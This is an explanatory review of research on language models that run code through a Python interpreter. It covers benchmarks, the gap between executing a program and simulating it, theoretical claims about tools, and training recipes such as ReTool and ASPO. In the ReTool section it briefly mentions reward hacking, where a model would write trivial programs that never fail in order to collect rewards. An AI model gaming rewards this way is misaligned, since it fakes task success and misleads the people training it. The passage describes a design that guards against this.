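In 2022, Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's difficulty with word problems came from the arithmetic. They made a harder version of GSM8K, a collection of school math problems in which half of the numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. The new version, GSM-Hard, replaces one number in each problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits.

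When OpenAI's Codex answered directly, its score fell from 19.7% on the original problems to 5.0% on the new ones. When it first reasoned in prose, the score fell from 65.6% to 23.1%. With a PAL program, the score fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. Using larger numbers in the prompt's worked examples hardly helped when Codex reasoned in prose.

Gao and colleagues then compared Codex's prose reasoning on 25 pairs of original and altered problems. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggested that the errors came mostly from arithmetic. In one pair, a bag has a 5% discount, and Codex correctly reasoned both times that the buyer pays 95% of the price. For a price of $140 it gave the right answer, $133. For a price of $3,921,772.07 its answer was almost $5,000 too high.

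One weakness of the test is that most of its answer key came from PAL. When a PAL program had solved the original problem, the researchers put the larger number into the same program and used its output as the correct answer. They checked 25 of these programs by hand and found no mistakes, but a program can get the original problem right by luck and still be wrong with the larger number. They worked out the answers themselves for only the last 50 problems, which PAL had failed to solve after 100 rounds of attempts.

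Second, some of the new problems make no sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. Codex answered −55,828,829. Pointing out that the question was impossible would have earned no credit.

Later work has also complicated the conclusion that large numbers mainly cause arithmetic errors. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested mostly small models on GSM8K problems with numbers of different sizes. To separate logical errors from arithmetic ones, the researchers had another model translate each solution into Python and ran the code, so any answer that was still wrong had to come from faulty logic. Logical errors also became more common as the numbers grew. An interpreter cannot correct those errors, and they may explain part of PAL's own 11-point drop.

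Word problems are a poor measure of arithmetic alone because, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out, they mix it with understanding the text and planning a solution. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports a simpler test, in which models had to add two random numbers of the same length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made some mistakes at 20 digits. The one exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually calculated the sum with a short Python script.

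## Why running the code helps

Unlike a model that reasons in prose, a model with an interpreter writes its solution as a program, and a separate machine runs it. Either difference could explain the higher scores. For instance, writing Python might make a model set out the problem more carefully, which would help even if nothing ran the program.

Gao and colleagues tested this briefly in 2022 by having Codex write a PAL program and then give the final answer itself, without an interpreter. It got 23.2% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the program and 65.6% when Codex reasoned in prose. The prose score shows that Codex could evidently do much of the arithmetic if it wrote down intermediate results. After finishing a program, it had to produce the answer in one step, so the low score may reflect the lack of room to work through the program.

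### One program, simulated and run

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of solving the same problems. In the first, each model reasoned in words and was told not to use code. In the second, it wrote a Python program, traced the program's execution in words, and gave the answer it reached. In the third, the researchers ran that same program in Python and recorded the result. Any gain from the first to the second comes from writing the solution as code, and any gain from the second to the third comes from having Python execute it, because the program is identical.

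The 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, shortest paths and integer programming. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, which makes 20,034 comparisons.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.21% |
| Writing a program and simulating it | 17.37% |
| Running the same program | 48.84% |

Writing the solution as code made almost no difference by itself. Reasoning in words and simulating the code differed by 0.15 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the code added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71), and all six models did much better when it was run. Simulation helped some models slightly and hurt others. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 14.1% when it reasoned in words and 12.9% when it simulated its programs.

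### Where the 31 points come from

Tong and colleagues break the gap down with a short calculation. Let C be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Running fails exactly when C does not happen, so its error rate is

Pr(not C)

Simulating can go wrong in two ways. The program may be correct and the model may simulate it badly, which happens with probability e_C. Or the program may be faulty, and then the model is wrong unless it reaches the right answer anyway, which happens with probability r. The error rate of simulating is therefore

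Pr(C) e_C + Pr(not C)(1 − r)

Subtracting the first error rate from the second gives the advantage of running:

Pr(C) e_C − Pr(not C) r

The first term, the share of all problems on which the run succeeded and the simulation failed, was 33.08%. The second, the share on which the simulation succeeded and the run failed, was 1.61%. The difference, 31.47 points, must equal the measured gap because the formula is just another way of counting the same trials.

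The programs were correct on 48.84% of the problems, so e_C is 33.08/48.84, or about 68%. This means that when a model had written a correct program but had to carry it out itself, it got the wrong answer about two times in three. Models rarely made up for a faulty program (r is only about 3%). Tong and colleagues point out that even this may overstate how often models repaired one, because a model can ignore its own code and answer from the question.

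About half of the programs failed even when Python ran them. In 70% of these failures, the program ran to the end but returned a wrong answer. The other programs had syntax errors, crashed or took too long.

### Which tasks benefit

The gap varies widely between kinds of task. Tong and colleagues group tasks by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Their figures are below, with some groups combined.

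| Tasks | Problems | In words | Simulating | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 arithmetic tasks with a fixed number of steps | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| 5 tasks with logarithmic or linear growth | 170 | 8.4% | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| 16 tasks with quadratic growth | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| 6 NP-hard tasks | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| 10 other tasks | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. The six NP-hard tasks alone account for about 17 of the 31 points. Some of that advantage may come from software libraries. The Python environment included PuLP, which passes integer programs to a ready-made solver. A program that calls such a solver does not contain the solver's steps, so a model that simulates the program has to solve the problem some other way.

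The ten tasks in the last row include sorting, which takes one line of Python, so a score of zero even when the model runs code suggests a problem with the answer format or the scoring. Without these tasks, the advantage of running code would be about 35 points.

Within a task, the advantage of running the code generally grew as problems got harder. The researchers used longer numbers in arithmetic and larger tables in dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from the solutions of smaller subproblems. Accuracy fell when the model reasoned in words or simulated the code, while running the code remained much more accurate.

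All of these tasks have a single answer that software can check. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on messier, multi-step tasks in commercial products. When the researchers gave 11 models a code tool, scores rose most on filtering by several conditions, collecting complete data and calculating totals. They rose less where the model had to pick the right threshold or work out which steps depended on others.

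### Stronger models

Tong and colleagues tested six models, most of them small or old: Codestral and Mixtral from Mistral, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5, GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Haiku 4.5. They also tested two stronger models on a sample of 350 problems.

| | In words | Simulating | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (42.6%) | 145 of 350 (41.4%) | 175 of 324 (54.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (52.7%) | 116 of 158 (73.4%) | 107 of 138 (77.5%) |

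Running the code comes out ahead for both models, but the totals differ, apparently because the researchers left out responses that their software could not read. This matters little for GPT-5.4, since running still scores 50.0% if every missing response counts as wrong. For Opus, the figures don't show whether running helped, because more than half of the simulations and runs are missing and the percentages therefore cover different sets of problems. Counting the missing responses as wrong would put running at 30.6% and reasoning in words at 49.7%.

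The same problem affects a test of Grok Code Fast 1, a model specialised in programming. It got 167 of 350 answers right by simulation (reported as 47.7%) and 159 of 284 right with its programs (reported as 56.0%). The programs therefore have the higher score, although simulation produced more correct answers.

The formula suggests that as a model gets better at simulating its own programs, e_C falls and running them helps less. If e_C reached zero, simulating would even be slightly better than running, because the model would sometimes notice that a faulty program had produced a wrong result. That comparison would slightly understate the benefit of running code, since the model in this experiment never saw its program's output. In current systems, the model sees the output and can react to an implausible result. Larger problems would also raise e_C again.

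### Whether prose contains something that code leaves out

Reasoning in prose and simulating code could produce equal scores even if the prose and code contained different information. To test whether the information was the same, Tong and colleagues had models translate their programs back into prose, then added the translation to the original question and asked for an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with the translated program and 56.5% with its original prose reasoning. Across the models they tested, they found no significant difference between scores with the translations and scores with the original reasoning.

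A separate run with Haiku varied how many examples the translator received. The translation did worse than the original every time, by 5.7 to 13.3 points. The translator may have translated poorly, or the prose may have contained something useful that the program lacked.

They also give a mathematical argument that code cannot be the worse of the two. They represent a solution as a core B, which determines the answer, and a surface U, which covers matters of style such as variable names or phrasing. Prose has the same core as code, and its surface is that of the code plus further random variation. For a linear predictor that puts weights v on the surface, the expected squared error is

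R_core + vᵀ Σ v

where R_core is the error due to the core and Σ is the covariance of the surface, a measure of how much it varies. Extra variation can only increase the second term, so the error with prose is at least as large as with code. The proof is correct, but it assumes that everything prose adds to code is noise, which is close to what it sets out to show.

### How models simulate a program

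Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, looked more closely at how models simulate code. They gave 11 models short programs in a reduced version of C, with complete formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final value of every variable. Then they changed the rules in two ways. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtract and − meant add. The other replaced the usual symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly ever appears in training data, and the rules defined what each letter did.

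Suppose a program computes 10 + 3. With the swapped rules the answer is 7, and a model can get it only by following the rules, because everything it has learned about the plus sign points to 13. The unfamiliar letters are easier in this respect, since the model has no habits to overcome. These are the percentages of correct answers on programs written by people, for five of the models and one of the two notations that the researchers used for the rules:

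| | Usual rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |

In a separate test, most models could match nearly every rule, including the swapped ones, to its English description, so trouble with the notation does not explain the drop. QwQ and DS-Qwen evidently computed what a program with those symbols normally does. The notation did matter somewhat, though, as QwQ scored 71% on the swapped programs when the researchers wrote the same rules in their other, coarser notation.

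Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of models without built-in reasoning by nearly 50 points under the usual rules, but it didn't raise them under the swapped rules.

Gemini 2.5 Pro handled short programs almost perfectly but struggled with programs that the researchers generated automatically, which had a median length of 794 lines, compared with 19 for the human-written ones. On the longer programs, it scored 69% with the usual rules, 47% with unfamiliar symbols and 39% with swapped ones. When models had to write out every execution step and the rule they applied, the best score even on the short programs was 35%, also from Gemini.

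Few programmers swap plus and minus, so a model that relies on the usual meanings of these operators is usually right about everyday code. But Python lets a program define its own meaning for +, and Thimmaiah and colleagues give an example in which adding an object that holds 10 to one that holds 3 yields 7. An interpreter applies that definition every time. Its accuracy also doesn't drop after several hundred lines, whereas Gemini and GPT-5-mini made many more mistakes on the long generated programs even under the usual rules.

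### What a tool makes reachable

These experiments concern how often a model gets the right answer. Lin and Xu make the stronger claim that tools let a model produce solutions it could not produce at all without them. They start from a result by Fang Wu and colleagues about reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes successful trajectories more likely. If the original model gives a trajectory zero probability, it can never discover that trajectory through this training. Wu and colleagues call this limit an "invisible leash", and Lin and Xu argue that a tool removes it.

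They define the support of a model with distribution p, for a question x, as the set of trajectories y that it can produce:

supp(p) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}

This set is too large to be of much use. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so unless the software discards low-scoring tokens, almost any text is in its support. Lin and Xu therefore also use a version with a threshold ε:

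supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}

Their first theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, the text-only model's support is a strict subset of the tool model's support. A proof has to show that the tool model can produce everything the text-only model can, and at least one output that the text-only model can't.

The something more comes from Lin and Xu's random oracle. Take a trajectory y* that contains the oracle's reply of m random bits. The tool model gets the reply by asking, and the text model has to guess it, so

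q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) · 2^(−m)

where q is the text model and p the tool model. If m is 20 and the tool model produces y* one time in ten, the text model produces it about one time in ten million. Any threshold between the two probabilities puts y* in one support and not in the other.

The oracle is an information tool, though, and the argument applies to an interpreter only if the calculation is too hard for the model to do on its own. Many calculations are easier than that. The product of two three-digit numbers is at most 20 bits long, but a model that has just read a program for multiplying them may well give the right product a probability of 1/2, which would make the factor 1/2 instead of 2^(−20). The model could also write out the multiplication and reach the same answer by a different trajectory.

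The other half of the proof also has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can decide never to call it, so it can produce anything a text model can. This shows only that each text trajectory keeps a probability above zero, while the theorem requires at least ε. To gain anything from the tool, the model has to call it some of the time, and this may leave less probability for answers in prose. If ε is 0.008, an answer with a probability of 0.010 without the tool might fall below ε with it, to 0.005.

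If the two models instead behave identically up to the tool call, as in the argument about the oracle, the text model will sometimes write a call and make up the reply. The tool model cannot produce that trajectory, because the tool supplies the reply. The theorem as stated therefore does not follow from the proof, though the gap matters little in practice because losing invented replies is hardly a drawback.

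### A limited number of tokens

Lin and Xu's second theorem is a better argument for running code, because it covers how much text a calculation needs. A program that checks every whole number up to ten million is a few lines long, and raising the limit to a billion adds two zeros. A model that checks them in prose has to write something about each number.

To make this precise, they group trajectories that use the same algorithm and treat each group as one strategy. They count all the tokens in a trajectory, including the prompt, the model's own text, and the tool's input and output. A strategy is feasible within a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one trajectory in that group using at most B tokens. They state the theorem with the quantifiers in this order: for any non-trivial algorithmic problem class, there is a problem size n_B such that, for any budget B, the strategies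 feasible for a text model are a strict subset of those feasible for a model with tools.

Read literally, this is false, because it requires a single problem size that is too large for every budget, and a large enough budget can cover any size. For example, if checking a number in prose takes ten tokens, checking 10,000 numbers takes 100,000 tokens, which is too much for a budget of 50,000 but not for one of 200,000. The proof instead shows that for every budget B there is a size n that is too large for it. Lin and Xu presumably meant this, since they write the size as n_B.

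The corrected version still depends on assumptions that many problems do not meet. Lin and Xu treat the cost of the program as constant, but their definition of that cost includes the prompt. One of their examples, solving n linear equations in n unknowns, takes a single line of Python. But if the user types the coefficients into the question, the prompt contains n² numbers, and the model has to copy all of them into the program.

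Suppose that each coefficient and each step of the calculation takes one token, that solving n equations by hand takes n³ steps, and that the limit is 131,072 tokens, the context length of gpt-oss-120b. The model can then solve up to 50 equations in prose, but needs a program for 51 to about 255. Beyond that, the question and the program no longer fit in the context together, because both contain the coefficients. To solve larger systems, the program would have to read the coefficients from a file.

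The theorem also compares strategies, and a model that can't carry out one strategy may be able to use another that takes fewer steps. In the savings example, multiplying the balance month by month takes 120 multiplications, and with daily compounding it would take 3,650. By squaring intermediate results, a model can raise a number to the 120th power in nine multiplications and to the 3,650th in fifteen. As the number of compounding periods grows, multiplying one period at a time becomes infeasible in prose long before repeated squaring does.

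The budget counts tokens but not running time. A loop over ten million numbers may finish in seconds, but Google's interpreter stops any program after 30 seconds, and for some problems the number of steps grows so fast that no computer could finish. A strategy also counts as feasible if the model has any chance of producing it. About half of the programs in Tong and colleagues' experiment were wrong, and the theorem does not cover how often a model writes a correct one.

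Some problems have a short description and a short answer, but every way of working them out in prose takes more tokens as the problem grows. For any token budget, there is a size at which the prose no longer fits but a program still does. The program must also finish within the interpreter's time and memory limits to be useful. Many searches and simulations are like this, including the polygon problem that Lin and Xu use as an illustration. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers m and n up to 100 allow a polygon with m sides of one length and n of another to fit in a certain circle. The model reduced the geometry to an equation with one unknown and wrote a program of under 30 lines that tested all 10,000 pairs.

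### The test on Qwen3-8B

Lin and Xu tested their claims on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. They trained it with reinforcement learning to use a Python interpreter, then compared it with a text-only model. They used the 60 problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 512 of the hardest problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems.

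They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k is large, pass@k can therefore be high even for problems the model rarely solves. With 256 attempts, a problem that the model solves one time in a hundred has a pass@k of 92%.

| | Tool, 1 attempt | Text, 1 attempt | Tool, 256 attempts | Text, 256 attempts |
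|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The tool model solved 79 Omni-MATH problems (15.4% of the total) that the text model failed to solve in 256 attempts, and failed on 9 (1.8%) that the text model solved. Some of these differences may be due to luck, because a model with a very small chance of solving a problem can succeed in one set of 256 attempts and fail in the next.

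To test whether the tool helped only with calculation, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1 to 5 by how far a standard algorithm could solve it. The tool model's lead was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but it was still about 9 points in the least algorithmic groups (rated 2.5 or below).

Lin and Xu explain this with examples in which the model uses code to explore. In one, it had to find the largest constant for which a statement about complex numbers always holds. It guessed √3 from a simple case, computed the roots of several other polynomials to see whether any contradicted the guess, and then looked for a proof. The interpreter did only arithmetic, but the results influenced which idea the model pursued.

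The comparison is weakened, however, because the tool model had extra training and the text model had none. Lin and Xu did train a text-only model in the same way, but for pass@k they used Qwen3-8B as Alibaba released it. They did this because earlier research had found that reinforcement learning improves a text model's first attempt, but that the untrained model overtakes it when both get many attempts. If so, the untrained model is the stronger baseline at 256 attempts but the weaker one at a single attempt, where part of the tool model's lead probably comes from training. Training might also account for some of the 9 points on the least algorithmic problems.

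The other weakness is that Lin and Xu cut off every response at 16,384 tokens, which is short for these models. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-8B scores 76.0% on AIME 2024 and 67.3% on AIME 2025 without tools when it can write up to 38,912 tokens. Those scores are within about two points of the tool model's single-attempt scores. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) measures the effect of the limit directly for the smaller Qwen3-4B. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the model scored 42.6% on AIME 2025, and 55.7% of its responses were cut off. With about 64,000 tokens, it scored 68.5%.

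Much of the advantage on a first attempt therefore seems to come from using fewer tokens. This agrees with the corrected second theorem, and it is useful in itself because shorter responses are cheaper and faster. It fits less well with the paper's conference abstract, in which Lin and Xu describe the problems their tool models solve as "fundamentally out of reach for pure-text models". To support that claim, the text model would have to fail in all 256 attempts even with a generous token limit.

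Later work has addressed the difference in training. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) includes a text-only model that was also trained with reinforcement learning. That model did worse than models that combined long reasoning with code, but better than models that used code and reasoned only briefly. For tasks with images, *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) estimates which of a tool user's successes a model could have achieved without learning to use tools at all. To do this, the researchers rewrote the tool steps in the training examples as plain reasoning and trained a text-only model on the result.

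## How models are trained to use an interpreter

In 2022, Codex needed only a few worked examples in its prompt to use an interpreter, with no change to its weights. Lin and Xu instead trained Qwen3-8B to use one with reinforcement learning. Many recent recipes start with a prompt that explains the tool, then train the model to imitate example trajectories, and finally train it with rewards for correct answers.

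### Prompting alone

The cheapest method is to tell a model in its prompt that it can run Python. Hwang and colleagues did this with two Alibaba models and gave them no further training. They used problems from five mathematics contests and collections: AIME for 2024, 2025 and 2026, HMMT (a student tournament named after Harvard and MIT), and BeyondAIME. These are the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

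| | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2% ± 5.5 | 29.8% ± 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 65.0% ± 5.7 | 62.6% ± 5.6 |

Both models scored slightly lower with the tool. For the 4B model, the ranges run from 59.3% to 70.7% without it and from 57.0% to 68.2% with it, which overlap so much that the drop may well be due to chance. Comparing the results problem by problem would be more sensitive, since the model attempted the same problems both times. Still, there is no sign that access to Python helped either model overall.

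Good examples can make a prompt more effective. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) argues for doing without special training. Its method, CodeAdapt, does not change the model's weights. The model alternates between prose and code for up to ten turns, and its prompt includes two example trajectories that the model itself produced.

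To find these examples, the researchers take five practice problems for each kind of task. The model attempts each problem six times and gets a second try at any attempt that isn't perfect. The researchers keep the three best attempts at each problem and test each one by putting it in the prompt while the model works on the other four problems. The two attempts from different problems that help most become the permanent examples. A correct solution that relied on luck or a special trick is unlikely to be chosen. Not counting second tries, the procedure takes 30 attempts and 60 tests per task, and it cost less than 25 dollars per model for all eight tasks. By comparison, training the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 from the ordinary model DeepSeek V3 cost about 300,000 dollars.

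The researchers compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. The reasoning models had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length in prose. The table gives averages over the four pairs for four of the eight tasks and for all eight together.

| | Ordinary model, prose only | Interpreter, no examples | CodeAdapt | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
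| Writing under constraints (Collie) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Reaching a target number (Countdown) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| AIME | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| All eight tasks | 46.6 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

Without examples, the interpreter again had little effect on the average score, and it lowered scores on typo correction and Countdown. Examples of prose reasoning, chosen in the same way but given without the interpreter, raised DeepSeek V3's average only from 44.7 to 50.1, compared with 70.1 under CodeAdapt.

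On AIME, CodeAdapt scores far below the reasoning models, and Zhang, Colas and colleagues do not claim that it can replace them. One of the four reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B Thinking, also had a higher overall average than its CodeAdapt counterpart. The reasoning models had neither an interpreter nor examples, so the comparison does not show how much they would have gained from the same help.

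Some of CodeAdapt's gains have little to do with running code. In a sample of trajectories from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model did about 80% of its reasoning in code on logic puzzles and about 20% on AIME, but it rarely used code on MuSR, a reading comprehension test. Its MuSR score still rose from 54.2 to 60.6.

### Learning from example trajectories

The next method, supervised fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. Researchers collect good trajectories and train the model to imitate them. Few people write such trajectories by hand, so most come from other models.

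Feng and colleagues built the examples for ReTool from mathematical reasoning written in prose. They had a model replace calculations with code and its output wherever code would help, then discarded examples with the wrong format or a wrong final answer. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes a more targeted method for Countdown. The researchers find the point where a model's prose solution contains an arithmetic mistake, insert a calculator call and the correct result there, and have a model write the rest.

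During training, the weights change so as to reduce the loss

L = −Σ m_k log π(x_k | x_1, ..., x_(k−1))

where x_k is the kth token of the example and π is the probability that the model gives it after reading all earlier tokens. Each m_k is 1 or 0, and together they form the loss mask. In most recipes, m_k is 1 for reasoning, code and the final answer, and 0 for whatever the tool returned.

If the model in the savings example gives a probability of 0.5 to a program token, 0.01 to an output token and 0.8 to an answer token, those tokens add 0.69, 4.61 and 0.22 to the loss, using natural logarithms. The output token's probability is low because digits are hard to guess before the program runs. The mask removes that token's 4.61 from the loss. Without the mask, it would make up 83% of the total, and training would mostly push the model to predict a balance that Python will calculate anyway.

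Researchers mask interpreter output during training for several reasons. *AgentMath* (2025) does so to keep the model from memorising the output, and Feng and colleagues do so to keep training stable. *ReToolSQL* (2026) adds that training a database-querying model on the database's replies would reward it for memorising the rows of that particular database. The masked tokens stay in the context, so the model still bases its next step on them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends training on the tokens the model chose and masking everything from the environment.

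Not all researchers agree that interpreter outputs should be masked during training. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference between masking outputs and including them in the imitation stage, so they included them. Two other papers from 2026 argue that masking discards useful information. Both concern agents that type commands into a computer's terminal, where the output depends on files and running programs as well as on the command.

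*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) added a second loss to the usual reinforcement learning, for predicting what the terminal would return. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, Qwen3-14B trained this way solved 10.79% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 5.17% after the usual training alone. The second loss had a weight of 0.05. At 0.1, results stagnated or got worse, and at 0.2 the model could end up issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless.

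In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) removed the mask only during imitation. After that stage, the masked version of Qwen3-4B scored 4.5% and the unmasked version 4.4%. After identical reinforcement learning, the masked version scored 5.6% and the unmasked version 7.2%. With Qwen3-8B, the unmasked version did worse on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

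These results may not carry over to calculation. Predicting what a command will do to a set of files helps an agent choose its next command better, but a model does not need to learn to predict the digits of a product, because Python can calculate them.

### Rewards and the group-relative advantage

In imitation training, a model learns from examples of another model using the tool. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own trajectories and a real interpreter runs the programs. Software then compares each final answer with the known correct one, so nobody has to grade the intermediate steps.

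A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of trajectories for the same question and gives each one an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the trajectory's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in that trajectory if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative. Training again masks the tool outputs.

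Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct trajectory gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If six of the eight were right, the correct ones would get 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

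The advantage applies to the whole trajectory. If the model writes a correct savings program and then miscopies the balance, training makes both the program and the mistake less likely. Good programs become more likely only over many trajectories, because they lead to correct answers more often. To keep any one batch from changing the model too much, the algorithm also limits how far it moves a token's probability. Hwang and colleagues set these limits at 20% below and 28% above the old value.

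### ReTool

ReTool, developed at ByteDance, is the standard example of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues trained it with PPO, which is older than GRPO and usually relies on a second network to estimate the expected reward. The choice of algorithm may matter little, since *R1-Code-Interpreter* compared the two and found similar results.

The reward in ReTool is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. ReTool gives no extra reward for code that runs, to avoid reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without doing the task. For example, a model could write trivial programs that never fail.

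They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and also made versions that left out one part of the recipe:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Imitation only, with interpreter | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, prose only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, with interpreter | 67.0% | 49.3% |

After learning only to imitate trajectories with code, the model scored about as well as it did after the full recipe in prose. Reinforcement learning with the interpreter added another 26 points on the 2024 problems and 15 on those from 2025. It took 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for the prose version. Feng and colleagues capped sequences at 16,384 tokens, as Lin and Xu did, so part of the lead may again come from code taking fewer tokens.

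The model's use of the tool changed during training, although the reward depended only on the answer. By the end, about 98% of responses contained code, the programs were nearly five times as long as at the start, and the first one came earlier in the response. The average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The model also began to repair its own programs, which the examples had not explicitly taught. In one case, a program failed because it called an undefined function, greedy. The model wrote that the functions had to be in the same scope and produced a version that ran. Such repairs were most common early in training and became rarer as more programs worked the first time.

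Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, repeated the recipe on smaller models, with GRPO instead of PPO. These are average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500:

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.2 | 33.1 | 44.7 |
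| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 33.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8 | 52.1 | 74.0 |

Reinforcement learning again contributed more than imitation. Imitation lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score from 43.8% to 40.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.5%. The training may partly have restored ability that the test conditions had suppressed, because the same model does better without tools when it can write longer answers.

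The style of the examples still affects scores after reinforcement learning. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the examples to include more checking, backtracking and working backwards from the goal. The final average rose from 44.7 to 49.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but fell from 74.0 to 65.6 for Qwen3-8B. They suspect the new examples disrupted patterns Qwen3-8B had already learned, such as writing long responses with frequent self-correction.

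### A bonus that penalised correct answers

A reward for correct answers leaves the model free to decide what the interpreter is for. Lin and Xu noticed that models often did most of their reasoning in prose and ran code only near the end, to carry out or check a last calculation. They suspected that models would explore more if they ran code earlier, so they added a bonus. A correct trajectory that contained code received

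R = 1 + δ (p − mean(p)) / std(p)

where p is the position of the first program in the response and δ is a negative number, which makes early code worth more. (They also capped the size of the bonus.) This looks harmless, since a small δ keeps the bonus well below the 1 for a correct answer. But training soon became unstable and the reward collapsed.

The trouble comes from the formula for the advantage. Suppose four trajectories all reach the right answer, with their first programs at different positions, and δ is −0.1:

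| First program at token | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with bonus | 1.13 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Advantage | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Without the bonus, all four advantages would be zero. With it, subtracting the mean removes the 1 that each trajectory earned for being correct, and dividing by the standard deviation scales the small differences that remain to a standard deviation of 1, so a bonus one-tenth as large would produce the same advantages. Half of the correct trajectories now get negative advantages. The last one gets −1.34, a heavier penalty than the −1 that a wrong answer receives in a group with no bonus and equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

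Lin and Xu's corrected method, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone. It first calculates the advantage A from correctness, then adjusts it for correct trajectories that contain code:

A′ = A + clip(δ (p − mean(p)) / mean(L), −kA, kA)

L is the length of a response. The clip function keeps the adjustment between −kA and kA, with k less than 1, so a positive advantage stays positive. The first formula exaggerated small differences when all the programs started at nearly the same point, and dividing by the average length avoids this too.

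Suppose the four correct trajectories are in a group with four wrong ones, so that A is 1 for each correct answer. If the average length is 10,000 tokens, δ is −2 and k is 0.7, their advantages become 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Trajectories with earlier code get larger advantages, but all four advantages remain positive. If the whole group is correct, which is the case where the original bonus did the most damage, A and both limits are zero, so there is no adjustment.

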